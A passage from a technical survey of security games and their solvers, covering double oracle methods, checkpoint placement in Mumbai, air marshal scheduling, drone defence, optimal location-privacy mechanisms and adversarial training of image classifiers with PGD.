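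| Round | Guard's list | Attacker's list | Solution of the small game | Attacker's payoff | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | guard A, attack A | 0 | attack B |
| 2 | A | A, B | guard A, attack B | 8 | guard B |
| 3 | A, B | A, B | guard A with probability 5/9, B with 4/9; attack A with 4/9, B with 5/9 | 40/9 | nothing |

In the third round, the attacker expects 40/9, or about 4.4, from attacking either A or B. C would bring him 4 and D only 2, so he has no better target to add. The guard would do worse by guarding C or D, which the attacker never attacks. The method stops with four of the eight pure strategies still unlisted. ORIGAMI gives the same probabilities for one guard.

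When the method stops, each side's strategy is a best response to the other's. The oracles have searched all pure strategies, including those not on the lists, so the result is a Nash equilibrium of the full game. In a zero-sum game, the defender's equilibrium strategy is also her best commitment. The method must stop because there are finitely many strategies to add.

The solver can also stop early with a known error. The attacker's best response to the defender's current strategy gives the most she can lose by using that strategy. Her best response to his current strategy gives the least he can win by using his. The value of the full game lies between these two amounts, so if they differ by 10, the defender's worst-case loss is at most 10 more than it would be with her best strategy.

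In general-sum games, the double oracle is not guaranteed to find the defender's best commitment. In Paruchuri and colleagues' game, which has rows a and b and columns c and d, it could start with a and c, the Nash equilibrium. It would then stop immediately, and the defender would get 2 instead of the 11/3 she gets from her best commitment.

### Finding the best route and the best checkpoints

RUGGED, the solver that Jain and colleagues built for road networks, uses the double oracle with a mixed-integer program for each side's best response. The defender's program takes the attacker's routes, each weighted by its probability and the value of its target, and looks for the checkpoints that block the most total weight.

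This is NP-hard because it contains the *set cover* problem, the problem of choosing a few sets that together include every item on a list. Here each street is a set, and its items are the routes that use it. With 30 routes and 5 checkpoints, deciding whether the police can block every route means deciding whether any 5 streets together include all 30 routes.

The attacker's problem is NP-hard for a different reason. The proof turns a 3-SAT formula with n variables into a chain of junctions. Some neighbouring junctions are joined by three parallel streets, one for each way of satisfying a condition in the formula, and others by two, for setting a variable to true or false. The police choose at random one of the 2n possible settings, such as "the second variable is false", and block every street labelled with it. The attacker's route has to set every variable to true or false, so the police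 catch him at least half the time. His risk is exactly one half only if his route never uses both "true" and "false" for the same variable, and such a route exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

Every round therefore requires solving two NP-hard problems. In the tests, these programs took far longer to solve than the linear program for the small game. They also grow as the method runs, because each must account for all the strategies the other side currently uses.

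In one test with two checkpoints and 50 junctions, RUGGED found the optimal strategy after only about 310 rounds, so it added at most about 310 strategies for each side. The network apparently had a one-way street from each junction to every later one, which would give 2⁴⁸, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, routes from the first junction to the last. After about 210 rounds the two bounds were already within 10 units of each other, or 1 per cent of the largest possible target value.

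### From southern Mumbai to the whole city

RUGGED's running time on real street networks grew quickly with the number of checkpoints. On a map of southern Mumbai with 252 junctions, it took 17 seconds for one checkpoint and about nine and a half hours for four.

Jain, Conitzer and Tambe developed a faster solver, SNARES, which avoids most of the NP-hard calculations. It first looks for any response better than those on the list, even if it isn't the best one. If this search fails, SNARES runs the exact program, so it still ends at an equilibrium, within a small numerical tolerance.

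The defender's quick search is greedy. It places the first checkpoint on the street that blocks the largest total weight of routes, removes those routes, and repeats this for the next checkpoint. The blocked weight is always at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the highest possible. For the attacker, SNARES uses a version of a standard shortest-path algorithm in which the length of a street is the extra risk of meeting a checkpoint there. The attacker's search has no similar guarantee.

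SNARES also takes its first checkpoint placements from the solution to a simpler game, in which the most valuable target is the only one. In that game, the police would do best to spread their checkpoints evenly at random over the smallest set of streets that cuts the target off. With 3 checkpoints and 12 streets in that set, they would catch the attacker a quarter of the time. For each starting placement, SNARES adds the attacker's shortest route that avoids the checkpoints.

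The researchers tested these ideas separately on random networks with 50 junctions, five targets and three checkpoints. RUGGED took 330 seconds on average. The better starting strategies alone reduced the average to 77 seconds, while random starting placements increased it to 435 seconds. The quick searches alone reduced it to 4.5 seconds. With them, SNARES needed the exact program in 1.7 per cent of rounds for the defender and 15.8 per cent for the attacker.

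The improvement was larger still on the streets of southern Mumbai.

| Junctions | Checkpoints | RUGGED | SNARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 4 | 33 s | 8 s |
| 129 | 4 | 3,140 s | 21 s |
| 252 | 1 | 17 s | 4 s |
| 252 | 2 | 626 s | 5 s |
| 252 | 4 | 34,345 s | 31 s |

The RUGGED times come from the 2011 paper, which used a computer with two gigabytes of memory, so newer equipment may explain part of the difference. It can't explain most of it, because SNARES took 6.5 seconds and RUGGED about 6,000 on random networks with 150 junctions in the same set of experiments.

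SNARES also solved the game on the full map of Mumbai, which has 9,503 junctions. The attacker could start from three places, and the researchers chose these and the targets arbitrarily.

| Checkpoints | 4 targets | 8 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 s | 27 s |
| 5 | 1,209 s | 7,289 s |
| 10 | 27 s | 130 s |
| 15 | 13 s | 101 s |

The hardest case, with five checkpoints and eight targets, took about two hours to solve. Adding more checkpoints made the problem easier, even though it greatly increased the number of possible placements. The researchers expected this from earlier work on security games. A likely reason is that with 10 or 15 checkpoints the police can nearly close off the most valuable targets, which leaves fewer difficult choices.

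Černý and colleagues found similar effects in games where both sides move. They compared the double oracle with a linear program for the full game on an artificial grid and on a map of Lower Manhattan with 87 junctions. The linear program couldn't solve even modest-sized games within six hours. The double oracle's final lists contained only two to five times as many routes as the equilibrium used. Cutting off each search for a best response after one second made the double oracle up to about three times faster on the Manhattan map.

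The size of these games did not reliably predict how hard they were to solve. In a simulation of poaching in a park in New York State, allowing more time steps sometimes made the problem easier, even though it increased the number of routes to about 10¹⁰. The extra steps let the poacher reach an area so rich in animals that he almost always went there.

### When the list has to be long

The proof that the double oracle stops shows only that it must stop once it has listed every pure strategy, and some games require the full list. Suppose a defender chooses a password of 30 binary digits and an attacker has one guess. In the only equilibrium, each side chooses among all 2³⁰ passwords with equal probability. The double oracle can't stop until both lists contain all of these passwords, more than a billion each, even though the equilibrium is easy to describe and both oracles are trivial to compute.

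The method can also take a long time to find a simple equilibrium. Suppose each player picks a whole number from 1 to N. The player with the higher number wins one point from the other, or two points if their number is higher by exactly one. Both should pick N. But if the lists start with only 1, the best response is 2. In the solution of the next small game, both players pick 2, and the best response to that is 3. The method adds every number up to N before it stops. If N is a billion, that takes a billion rounds, but if the lists had started with N, the method would have stopped immediately.

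Coverage games never need such long lists. With 100 targets, every achievable set of coverage probabilities comes from some mixture of at most 101 assignments, as Sinha and colleagues note in more general terms. But the double oracle may not find such a short list quickly.

The two approaches therefore suit different problems. A compact model avoids listing strategies and can guarantee a polynomial running time, but only if a few probabilities determine both sides' payoffs and real schedules can produce those probabilities. The double oracle can handle any zero-sum game in which best responses can be computed. It still lists strategies, but only as many as it needs, and nobody knows in advance how many that will be.

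### Thousands of flights

In 2017, exact methods still could not schedule air marshals at full scale. Sinha and colleagues reported that the best exact solver, ASPEN, could handle about 200 flights, while about 3,500 international flights left the United States each day. ASPEN adds the defender's assignments as needed, much like one half of a double oracle. Another exact solver, for airport passenger screening, could handle 110 flights an hour, but 220 could leave Atlanta in an hour.

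The same paper proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always find an air-marshal schedule within a logarithmic factor of the best one. It instead presents a fast approximation that often works well but has no useful guarantee for large problems. The method first calculates coverage probabilities without checking whether real schedules can produce them, then draws an assignment by comb sampling. If this puts two marshals on one flight, the method cancels assignments until no flight has more than one.

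The tests compared this approximation with an exact solver on random games with 10 marshals and 1,000 possible schedules of five flights each. The exact solver reached its one-hour limit at 700 flights, while the approximation took a few seconds. The approximation's loss fell from 19 per cent of the defender's payoff at 300 flights to 5 per cent at 900. But at 900 flights the exact solver was past its limit, so the 5 per cent is presumably measured against the best schedule it had found in an hour, and the true loss could be larger.

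A 5 per cent loss is also more serious than it sounds, because 10 marshals can protect at most 50 of the 900 flights. In these games, the defender's payoff is −1 if a marshal is on the attacked flight and between −2 and −10 if not. With no marshals she gets −10, and by a rough calculation the best schedule gets her no more than about −7.6. A 5 per cent loss is then about 0.4, or at least a sixth of the improvement the marshals provide.

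The approximation handled 3,500 flights in under five seconds, but the paper does not report its loss at that size. For passenger screening, it took less than 25 seconds with 280 flights, and its average loss was at most 1.5 per cent in the games that the exact solver could finish.

### Drones over a city

Some recent work does not attempt exact solutions. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which a defender uses drones to protect a city from several attacking drones. The game is sequential because each attacking drone can strike several targets and the defender can redirect her drones after every strike. She learns where an attacking drone is when it first strikes.

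The tests used street maps of 80 cities, with between about 2,200 and 277,000 junctions. In most tests, each side had four drones that could fly for six time steps, and each attacking drone could strike up to four times. By a rough count, one drone in the largest city has about 250 million possible routes, so four drones have about 4 × 10³³ joint routes. The defender has even more strategies, because each one must specify a reaction to everything she might observe.

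The solver, S2D2, divides the problem into smaller ones by grouping the valuable targets into neighbourhoods, 32 of them in the tests with four defending drones. For each neighbourhood, it approximately solves a game between one attacking and one defending drone, using several values for the probability that a defending drone is there. A mixed-integer program then uses the results to decide how often to send a defending drone to each neighbourhood.

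S2D2 took 3.5 hours on one processor for the largest city. Its running time depends strongly on how far the drones can fly. In a city with 28,671 junctions, it took 16 or 17 minutes when the drones could fly for seven steps and 66 minutes for eight.

The paper proves a limit on how far S2D2's strategy can be from the best one, provided certain conditions hold. For instance, the neighbourhoods must be so far apart that no drone can reach a valuable target in another before its battery runs out. Real cities need not meet these conditions, so the experiments compare S2D2 with a simple rule that sends each defending drone towards the nearest target it can still save. With randomly generated target values, the defender lost on average 2.84 times as much under this rule as under S2D2.

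The researchers also tested S2D2 on six cities, using target values from seven security officials. When S2D2 considered only three values for the probability that a defending drone is present, it did worse than the simple rule in one city. With ten values, it did better than the rule in all six.

In all these tests, the attacker followed the strategy S2D2 calculated for him, which only approximates his best response. A better attack could do more damage against either defence, so the measured losses are lower bounds on what a fully adaptive attacker could inflict. For the same reason, a privacy score against one fixed attack is only an upper bound on the user's privacy.

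## Tests on location traces

In the location problem, unlike in the drone game, a computer can find the attacker's exact best response, so researchers can score any mechanism against that response. Shokri and colleagues did this with movement data from Lausanne, Switzerland. They picked 11 people at random and used one month of each person's movements between 8 am and 8 pm. A user's profile was the share of her visits that fell in each of the 30 most popular regions.

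### Two mechanisms and two attacks

The study compared the optimal mechanism with a simple and popular one, the basic mechanism, which reports either the true region or one of its k − 1 nearest neighbours, each with probability 1/k. For each k from 1 to 30, the researchers calculated the basic mechanism's quality loss and allowed the optimal mechanism to lose the same amount, so that neither could gain privacy just by losing more quality than the other.

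They also compared two attacks. The optimal attack comes from the attacker's linear program. The Bayesian attack works out how likely each region is, given the report, and then guesses each region with that probability. (This follows the paper's formula. Its text instead has the attacker pick the likeliest region when all errors count equally, which would make the two attacks the same in that case.)

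The home-or-clinic example shows why the Bayesian attack is weaker. With k = 2, the basic mechanism reports home or clinic with equal probability, so the attacker learns nothing from the report and can use only the user's habits. A Bayesian attacker guesses home 60 per cent of the time and is wrong with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. An optimal attacker always guesses home and is wrong with probability 0.4.

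For one user, the researchers plotted all four combinations.

| Mechanism | Attack | Result | Who would switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Bayesian | the user's favourite | the attacker |
| Basic | Optimal | the attacker's favourite | the user |
| Basic | Bayesian | can look better than optimal against optimal | both |
| Optimal | Optimal | stable | neither |

Only the last pair is stable, because in every other pair at least one side can do better by changing its method. The attack in this pair has to be the one from the dual program, and it may randomise between equally good guesses. If the attacker used another best response to the same mechanism, the user might do better by changing her mechanism.

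The third row is misleading. When k was large, the basic mechanism scored higher against the Bayesian attack than the optimal mechanism did against the optimal attack, so someone who tested the basic mechanism only against the Bayesian attack would wrongly conclude that it was better. The same happens in the small example, where the basic mechanism scores 0.48 although no mechanism can guarantee more than 0.4.

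The mathematics guarantees that the optimal mechanism does at least as well as the basic one against the optimal attack, so the traces can only show how much better it does. The advantage was largest when the user accepted little quality loss and disappeared when she set no limit on that loss.

For one user, both mechanisms sent a false location about 87 per cent of the time. The basic mechanism kept its reports close to the true region, while the optimal one spread them over most of the map, including regions she often visited. It could do this because the researchers counted every false report as equally bad, however far it was from the true location.

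### Distortion privacy, differential privacy, or both

Shokri later used data on ten users from the same campaign, this time with all 300 cells. He measured the attacker's expected error, which he calls distortion privacy, in kilometres. He again gave every false report the same penalty, however far it was from the true location.

The first test had four steps, which he repeated for each user and for values of ε from 0.15 to 0.9:

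1. Find the cheapest mechanism that satisfies differential privacy with this ε.
2. Calculate the attacker's error under the best attack on it.
3. Find the cheapest mechanism that guarantees the same error without differential privacy.
4. Find the cheapest mechanism that satisfies both requirements.

As ε rose, the attacker's error fell below one kilometre for all users. For the same error, the mechanism from step 3 sent far fewer false reports than the other two. Those two necessarily had the same utility loss, because the mechanism from step 1 already gives the error that step 4 requires. It therefore satisfies both requirements, and no mechanism with a lower utility loss can satisfy them.

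In a further test, the two requirements were set independently. In every experiment, the joint mechanism gave as much privacy as the better of the two separate mechanisms, and its utility loss was no greater than the larger of their losses, which was always that of the differentially private one. This result is more informative, but it does not hold in general. Suppose the user in the home-or-clinic example counts a missed clinic visit as an error of 2 and requires an average error of 0.5. Meeting this requirement alone takes a false-report rate of 0.25, and differential privacy with ε = ln(7/3) alone takes a rate of 0.3. Meeting both takes a rate of 0.32.

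The extra quality loss from differential privacy in the Lausanne tests also depends on how the user measures privacy and quality loss. *Optimal Geo-Indistinguishable Mechanisms for Location Privacy* (Bordenabe, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2014) shows that it disappears if she uses the same distance for both. If the attacker could reduce his error by replacing each report with a better guess, the phone could make the same replacement before sending the report. The reports would then be closer to the truth and still differentially private, because processing a report can't reveal anything more about the secret. But the phone was already using the differentially private mechanism with the smallest quality loss, so no such replacement exists.

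The attacker's best strategy is therefore to believe the reports, and his error then equals the quality loss. No other mechanism with the same loss can give more privacy, because he could believe its reports too and have the same error. This result doesn't apply to Shokri's tests, because he measured privacy in kilometres and quality by whether the report was true.

### When the attacker knows more

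All these error figures assume that the attacker knows only the user's profile. Bordenabe and colleagues give the example of a user whose habits differ between morning and afternoon. An attacker who knows the time of day then has more information about her than her average profile contains.

Suppose the home-or-clinic user is at home 90 per cent of the time in the morning and 30 per cent in the afternoon, and sends the same number of reports in each. Her average is still 60 per cent. The table compares two of the phones from the earlier example, both of which send a false report 30 per cent of the time.

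| Mechanism | Attacker's error from average habits | Attacker's error if he uses the time of day |
|---|---|---|
| False three times in ten at both places | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Coin toss at home, truth at the clinic | 0.30 | 0.125 |

The two phones look equally good to a designer who uses the average profile. Against the better-informed attacker, the first phone loses a third of its privacy and the second loses more than half. Only the first satisfies differential privacy.

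Shokri ran a similar test on the Lausanne profiles. He designed the mechanisms for the original profile, then gave the attacker a sharper one with more evidence about the places the user visited most, such as home and work. The attacker's error fell for all the mechanisms, but it fell less for the differentially private ones. The comparison somewhat favours the differentially private mechanisms, because Shokri had matched the mechanisms on privacy but not on utility, and the differentially private ones sent more false reports. Bordenabe and colleagues nevertheless found the same pattern on two other sets of real traces. The 2012 mechanism gave the most privacy for the profile it was designed for, but theirs could give significantly more for other profiles.

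The designer's profile of the user may also be wrong, and the Lausanne studies do not test this. Both estimated each user's profile from her traces and calculated the attacker's error with that same profile, rather than designing a mechanism on one month's movements and attacking it on the next month's. If the user changes jobs, an attacker with an old profile will make more mistakes than calculated, and one who has noticed the change may make fewer. The 2012 profiles also leave out rarely visited regions, although a user may care most about hiding a single visit to an unusual place.

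The attacks were also calculations, so the studies can't show how often a real company or eavesdropper would try one, or what else they would know. With only 10 or 11 users from one city, the studies are also weak evidence of how much privacy people in general could get.

### 27 million comparisons

Shokri says the computation his programs require grows quadratically with the number of places for distortion privacy and cubically for differential privacy. With 300 cells, distortion privacy needs about 90,000 privacy constraints and differential privacy needs 300 × 299 × 300, or about 27 million.

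Most of the 27 million constraints have little effect. With ε = 0.6 per kilometre, two cells half a kilometre apart must produce each report with probabilities that differ by at most 35 per cent. For two cells ten kilometres apart, one probability may be 403 times the other. Shokri tested his shortcut of dropping the constraints for cells further apart than some threshold, and did the same for reports far from the true cell. As he raised the threshold, the error shrank towards zero and the computing time grew. Even a fairly small threshold gave almost the same privacy as the full program.

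Many distant constraints are also redundant. If A, B and C lie one kilometre apart along a straight road, the constraints for neighbours give

p(o|A) ≤ exp(ε) · p(o|B) ≤ exp(2ε) · p(o|C),

which is already the constraint for A and C. Bordenabe and colleagues use this to build a sparse graph of places and keep only the constraints for pairs that the graph links directly. The number of constraints then grows with the square of the number of places instead of the cube.

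On a real map, the path through the graph is usually longer than the straight line, so the implied constraint is weaker than the original. The designer can compensate with a smaller ε. For example, in a grid of 20 by 15 square cells, linking each cell only to those above, below and beside it takes 565 links. With two directions per link and 300 reports, this gives 339,000 constraints, about 80 times fewer than before. The longest detour adds 41 per cent to the straight-line distance, so dividing ε by 1.41 restores the original guarantee but produces more false reports. Adding the diagonal links nearly doubles the number of constraints but cuts the longest detour to 8 per cent. Bordenabe and colleagues build their graphs with a greedy algorithm, and in their experiments the extra quality loss was not significant.

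### Splitting the program

Even a few hundred places can be too many for the full program. In *Time-Efficient Locally Relevant Geo-Location Privacy Protection*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2024) timed the program on a desktop computer, using a grid laid over the road map of Rome.

| Places | Full program | Local method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27 s | 1.3 s |
| 200 | 288 s | 1.4 s |
| 300 | over 1,800 s | 1.3 s |
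| 400 | over 1,800 s | 1.2 s |

Doubling the number of places from 100 to 200 multiplies the constraints by eight, and it multiplied the running time by more than ten.

There are two standard ways to split a large linear program. *Dantzig-Wolfe decomposition* suits programs whose parts share only a few constraints. Here, the privacy constraints for one report never involve the probabilities of another, so the program would split into one part per report if the probabilities for each place didn't have to add up to 1. A master program assigns a dual value to each of these sums. Solving each part then gives the set of probabilities that minimises its objective, adjusted by the current dual values. The master program combines the sets found so far and updates the dual values. It adds a new set only when this helps, much as the double oracle adds strategies.

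*Benders decomposition* suits programs whose parts share only a few variables. Solving a master program gives values for the shared variables and an estimate of each part's contribution to the objective. Each part is then solved with those values fixed. If a part has no solution or its estimate is too low, the master program gets a new constraint that excludes that combination of values and estimate. The master program's value is always a lower bound on the true minimum, and any complete solution gives an upper bound. Qiu and colleagues stop when the two bounds differ by less than ten metres.

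The local method combines Benders decomposition with smaller problems. Each user considers only the places near her, and the shared variables are weights that keep different users' mechanisms consistent. The privacy guarantee between users is no longer strict for every report, but in the tests an average of 99.81 per cent of the unguaranteed constraints still held.

The local method has a more serious problem. Phones are too slow to solve the programs, so a server does it. Telling the server which places are near the user would reveal roughly where she is, so she uploads only the coefficients of her program. Qiu and colleagues argue that these are hard to trace back to places, since each coefficient matched about 103 entries in the server's table on average.

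*DISTA-LP* (Oluwole, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares two authors with the first, points out that this isn't enough. The coefficients are computed from the true place without any randomness. If two places lead to different uploads, anyone who sees the upload can tell the places apart with certainty, and differential privacy fails for every ε. The upload is in effect another report, which the original program doesn't account for.

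In DISTA-LP, each user takes a neighbourhood of 20 places, compresses the coefficients into a short list of numbers, and adds noise before uploading them. The noise is meant to make distances look shorter than they are, since a shorter distance gives a stricter privacy constraint. The server rebuilds approximate coefficients and solves the program by Benders decomposition. The uploads use up part of the user's total ε, so less remains for the location report.

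Oluwole and colleagues put the limit for centralised solvers at about 500 places in their setting. They tested DISTA-LP with up to 6,000 places on road maps of three cities. With ε = 4 per kilometre, the average times were:

| Places | Rome | London | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.0 s | 2.1 s | 0.9 s |
| 4,000 | 4.7 s | 0.5 s | 18.3 s |
| 6,000 | 2.8 s | 2.2 s | 2.8 s |

The full program reached the 1,800-second limit in every case. By the paper's estimate, it would need more than 25 terabytes of memory for 2,000 places and 27 times as much for 6,000. The running times for DISTA-LP don't rise steadily with the size of the map, probably because they depend more on the users' neighbourhoods than on the total number of places.

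DISTA-LP's average distance between the true and the reported place across the three cities was about half that of standard random noise. It was also 49 per cent smaller than that of PAnDA, a rival method, although PAnDA needed less than half a second. The paper also reports a 50 per cent improvement over centralised linear programming, but only over a coarse version with an 8-by-8 grid. The full program never finished, so nobody knows how far DISTA-LP is from the best mechanism.

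Standard Laplace noise moves a location by 2/ε on average, so its error should fall from 500 metres at ε = 4 to 200 metres at ε = 10. In the paper's results, that error hardly changes, and neither does the error of DISTA-LP in most cases. Something other than the noise must account for most of the error, perhaps a short list of places that the phone may report. The improvement of one half may therefore be weak evidence about the trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

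The evidence for privacy is also weak. DISTA-LP checks its uploads by sampling, with a target that at most one in 10,000 exceeds the allowed privacy loss. But the experiments used only 100 samples. Even if none exceeds the limit, the true rate could be as high as 3 per cent. Supporting the target with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 samples without a violation, and the paper's own, looser formula would require about 180 million.

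### Reports that follow one another

The programs so far assume that a user's reports are far enough apart in time to be independent. Navigation and friend-finding apps request her location much more often. Suppose the home-or-clinic phone gives a false report three times in ten and sends five independent reports during one visit. The attacker can guess the location reported most often, which lowers his chance of error from 30 to 16 per cent. Under differential privacy, the values of ε add up, so five reports with ε = 0.5 together guarantee no more privacy than a single report with ε = 2.5.

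The phone could repeat its first report until the user moves, but movement gives the attacker information too. *Prolonging the Hide-and-Seek Game* (Theodorakopoulos, Shokri and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a 5 by 5 grid of cells. The user moves at most one cell at a time, including diagonally, and her phone reports a cell from the 3 by 3 square around her.

She starts at (2,2), and the phone reports (2,2). The attacker knows that she is in one of nine cells. She then moves to (3,3), and the phone reports (4,4). This report alone would also leave nine cells, but she could have reached only four of them from any of the first nine, so the paper puts the attacker's chance of a correct guess at 1/4 instead of 1/9. If all her moves are equally likely, he can raise that chance to 4/9 by guessing (3,3), because there are four ways to reach it, two ways to reach each of its two neighbours,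 and one way to reach (4,4).

If the first report had been (1,1), the second would have exposed her completely, because the only route that fits both reports runs from (2,2) to (3,3). Her first location would have been safe until the phone sent the second report, so a report can damage privacy the user already had. A report can also limit later choices, because after reporting (1,1) the phone can no longer report (4,4) from (3,3) without exposing her.

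Theodorakopoulos and colleagues therefore set up a new leader-follower game for each report. The attacker knows the earlier reports and how likely the user is to move from any place to any other. The user decides what to protect, such as her current and previous locations, her next one, or a place she passes through without using the app. The phone then chooses its report based on what the attacker knows and what the user wants to protect.

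Protecting the user's current and previous locations together makes the programs much larger, because the secret is then a pair of places. With 30 places there are 900 pairs. With 300 there are 90,000, and the mechanism for a single report has 27 million probabilities. The mechanism also depends on what the phone has already sent, so the researchers suggest that the phone look it up in a table prepared in advance. If it depends on the last two reports and there are 30 places, the table needs 900 mechanisms.

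Each game takes the earlier reports as given, so the best choice at each step may not always produce the best plan for a whole day. On real trajectories, the method still protected users better than mechanisms that consider only the current location. The privacy a user could get depended strongly on how predictable her movements were.

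## Adversarial training of machine-learning models

In the location problem, a computer can calculate the attacker's best response exactly, and a linear program replaces the search. Nobody knows an efficient way to do either for a neural-network image classifier. Designers instead use *adversarial training*, which keeps the nested formulation but replaces the exact best response with the best attack a computer can find quickly.

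The attacker in this setting leaves the training data alone and alters the inputs to the finished model. He might change every pixel of a photograph so slightly that no person would notice, yet the network then mistakes a ship for a frog. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the designer's problem as

minimise over θ the average, over images x with labels y, of max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y).

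Here θ is the network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and δ is the attacker's change to the image. S is the set of allowed changes, usually those that change each pixel value by at most ε. The loss L is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability.

Both the attacker and the defender have too many options to list. CIFAR-10, a standard test set, contains small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255. With ε = 8, the attacker can choose from up to 17 values for each number, which allows about 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered versions of a single image. ResNet-18, one of the smaller networks in these tests, has about 11 million weights for the defender to set. Even if each weight could take only two values, the number of possible networks would have 3.3 million digits.

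The attacker can treat each image separately, as the location attacker treats each report, but no known shortcut finds the best of an image's 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions.

### A few steps for the attacker, one for the model

A computer can, however, calculate the *gradient* of the loss, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel value or each weight. Adversarial training uses it for both sides:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a small random change to each.
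2. For each pixel value, find out whether raising or lowering it increases the loss, and move it a fixed amount in that direction. If this takes it more than ε from the original, move it back to the limit. Repeat this step several times.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss on the altered images with respect to the weights, and change the weights slightly to reduce the loss.
4. Go on to the next batch.

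The attack in step 2 is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of size 2 with ε = 8. Each attack step takes about as much computation as one update of the model, so training takes roughly eight times as long as usual.

PGD finds a change that no small adjustment improves, but a better one may exist elsewhere. To see how much PGD misses, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images with very similar losses. This suggests that an attacker who relies on gradients will rarely do much better, although an isolated image with a far higher loss could still exist.

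### One step on a two-feature classifier

For a linear classifier, the maximum loss an attacker can cause has a formula. Suppose an input has two features, x = (1, 0.3), and its correct class is +1. The classifier has weights w = (1, 2) and predicts +1 if the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. The loss is 1 minus the score, or 0 if the score is above 1. The attacker may change each feature by up to 0.5.

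The score is a sum, so he can attack each feature separately. Both weights are positive, and he therefore lowers both features by 0.5. In general, the lowest score he can reach is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − ε(|w₁| + |w₂|),

which here is 1.6 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.1. The altered input is (0.5, −0.2) and the loss on it is 0.9.

The gradient of this loss with respect to the weights is (−0.5, 0.2), which is the altered input with its signs reversed. A training step of size 1 subtracts this gradient from the weights, giving (1.5, 1.8). Repeating the two moves gives the following results.

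| Steps | Weights | Score without attack | Score under attack | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | (1.5, 1.8) | 2.04 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 2 | (2, 1.6) | 2.48 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 3 | (2.5, 1.4) | 2.92 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 4 | (3, 1.2) | 3.36 | 1.26 | 0 |

Ordinary training would have changed nothing, because the original score of 1.6 already gives a loss of 0. Adversarial training reduces the weight on the second feature, whose sign the attacker can reverse. To fool the classifier, the attacker must change both features by 0.53 at the start and by 0.8 after four steps.

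The designer's problem becomes a linear program when she replaces the maximum with the formula and the absolute values with extra variables. In a neural network, the score isn't a sum of separate effects of the pixels, and there is no such formula.

### Danskin's theorem

In step 3 the designer treats the attack as fixed, although the attacker will adapt to the new weights. The justification is a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s. Write φ(θ) for the highest loss the attacker can cause when the weights are θ. Suppose that S is closed and bounded and that the gradient of the loss with respect to θ exists and is continuous. If there is only one best attack δ\*, then

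gradient of φ at θ = gradient of L(θ, x + δ\*, y) with respect to θ, with δ\* held fixed.

A small change in the weights may shift the best attack slightly, but at the attacker's maximum this shift can't increase the loss to first order, so the designer can ignore it when computing the gradient. In the two-feature example, differentiating the formula for the attacked loss gives (−1 + 0.5, −0.3 + 0.5) = (−0.5, 0.2), the same gradient as before.

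If there are several best attacks, the theorem gives only the slope of φ in each direction h, which is the largest slope that any of those attacks produces in that direction. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that a step against the gradient at one of these attacks can increase the worst-case loss, however small the step. This contradicts the conclusion of Mądry and colleagues that stepping against the gradient at any one best attack still reduces φ.

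Cevher gives a one-line example in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. The loss is θδ, and the attacker picks δ between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss φ is then |θ|, which is lowest at θ = 0, where every δ is a best attack. If the computer returns δ = 1 there, the gradient is 1 and the designer moves θ below 0, which raises the worst-case loss. The original proof showed that φ rises in the direction of the gradient and inferred that it falls in the opposite direction, but at a kink like this one φ rises in both directions.

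For losses that are convex in the weights, the 2025 thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* states a version of the theorem that handles the kink by taking all weighted averages of the gradients at the different best attacks. In the example, these averages are all the numbers from −1 to 1. Since they include 0, θ = 0 is the minimum.

Latorre and colleagues used the correct version of the theorem to choose better directions. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training and training was more stable. Ordinary PGD training nevertheless did better on networks with two common components, ReLU units and batch normalisation, and the paper says that current theory can't explain why. (A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise.)

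### When the inner attack is weak

Danskin's theorem also assumes the best possible attack, which PGD isn't guaranteed to find. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) says the theorem "does not strictly apply". Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the true maximum for an attacker confined to a smaller region around it, so training makes progress against that weaker attacker. Their argument is correct, but this training may not help against an attacker who can leave the region.

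Suppose the attack search in the two-feature example fails and returns the original input. The loss and its gradient are both 0 there, so training stops even though the true worst-case loss is 0.9.

A larger experiment by Mądry and colleagues shows the same problem in a different form. They trained a wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways: on ordinary images, against a one-step attack that moves each pixel value by the full ε, and against seven-step PGD. The table gives the percentage of test images each network classified correctly.

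| Training | No attack | One-step attack | 7-step PGD | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| One-step attack | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7-step PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

The network trained against the one-step attack seems almost perfectly robust to that attack, but PGD fools the network on every image. The network classifies images altered by the one-step attack more accurately than unaltered ones. The one-step attack makes only a narrow range of changes, and the network learned to recognise them instead of resisting changes in general.

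The loss caused by an inexact attack can therefore make a defence look better than it is, but never worse, which is the dangerous kind of error. A privacy score against one fixed attack has the same problem, whereas the bound in Shokri's location program holds against every attack.

The network trained against PGD loses only some of its accuracy under a stronger version of the attack. It is more accurate against attackers who know less about it. Under seven-step PGD, its accuracy was 64.2 per cent when attackers prepared the altered images on a separately trained copy of the network, compared with 50.0 per cent when they used the network itself.

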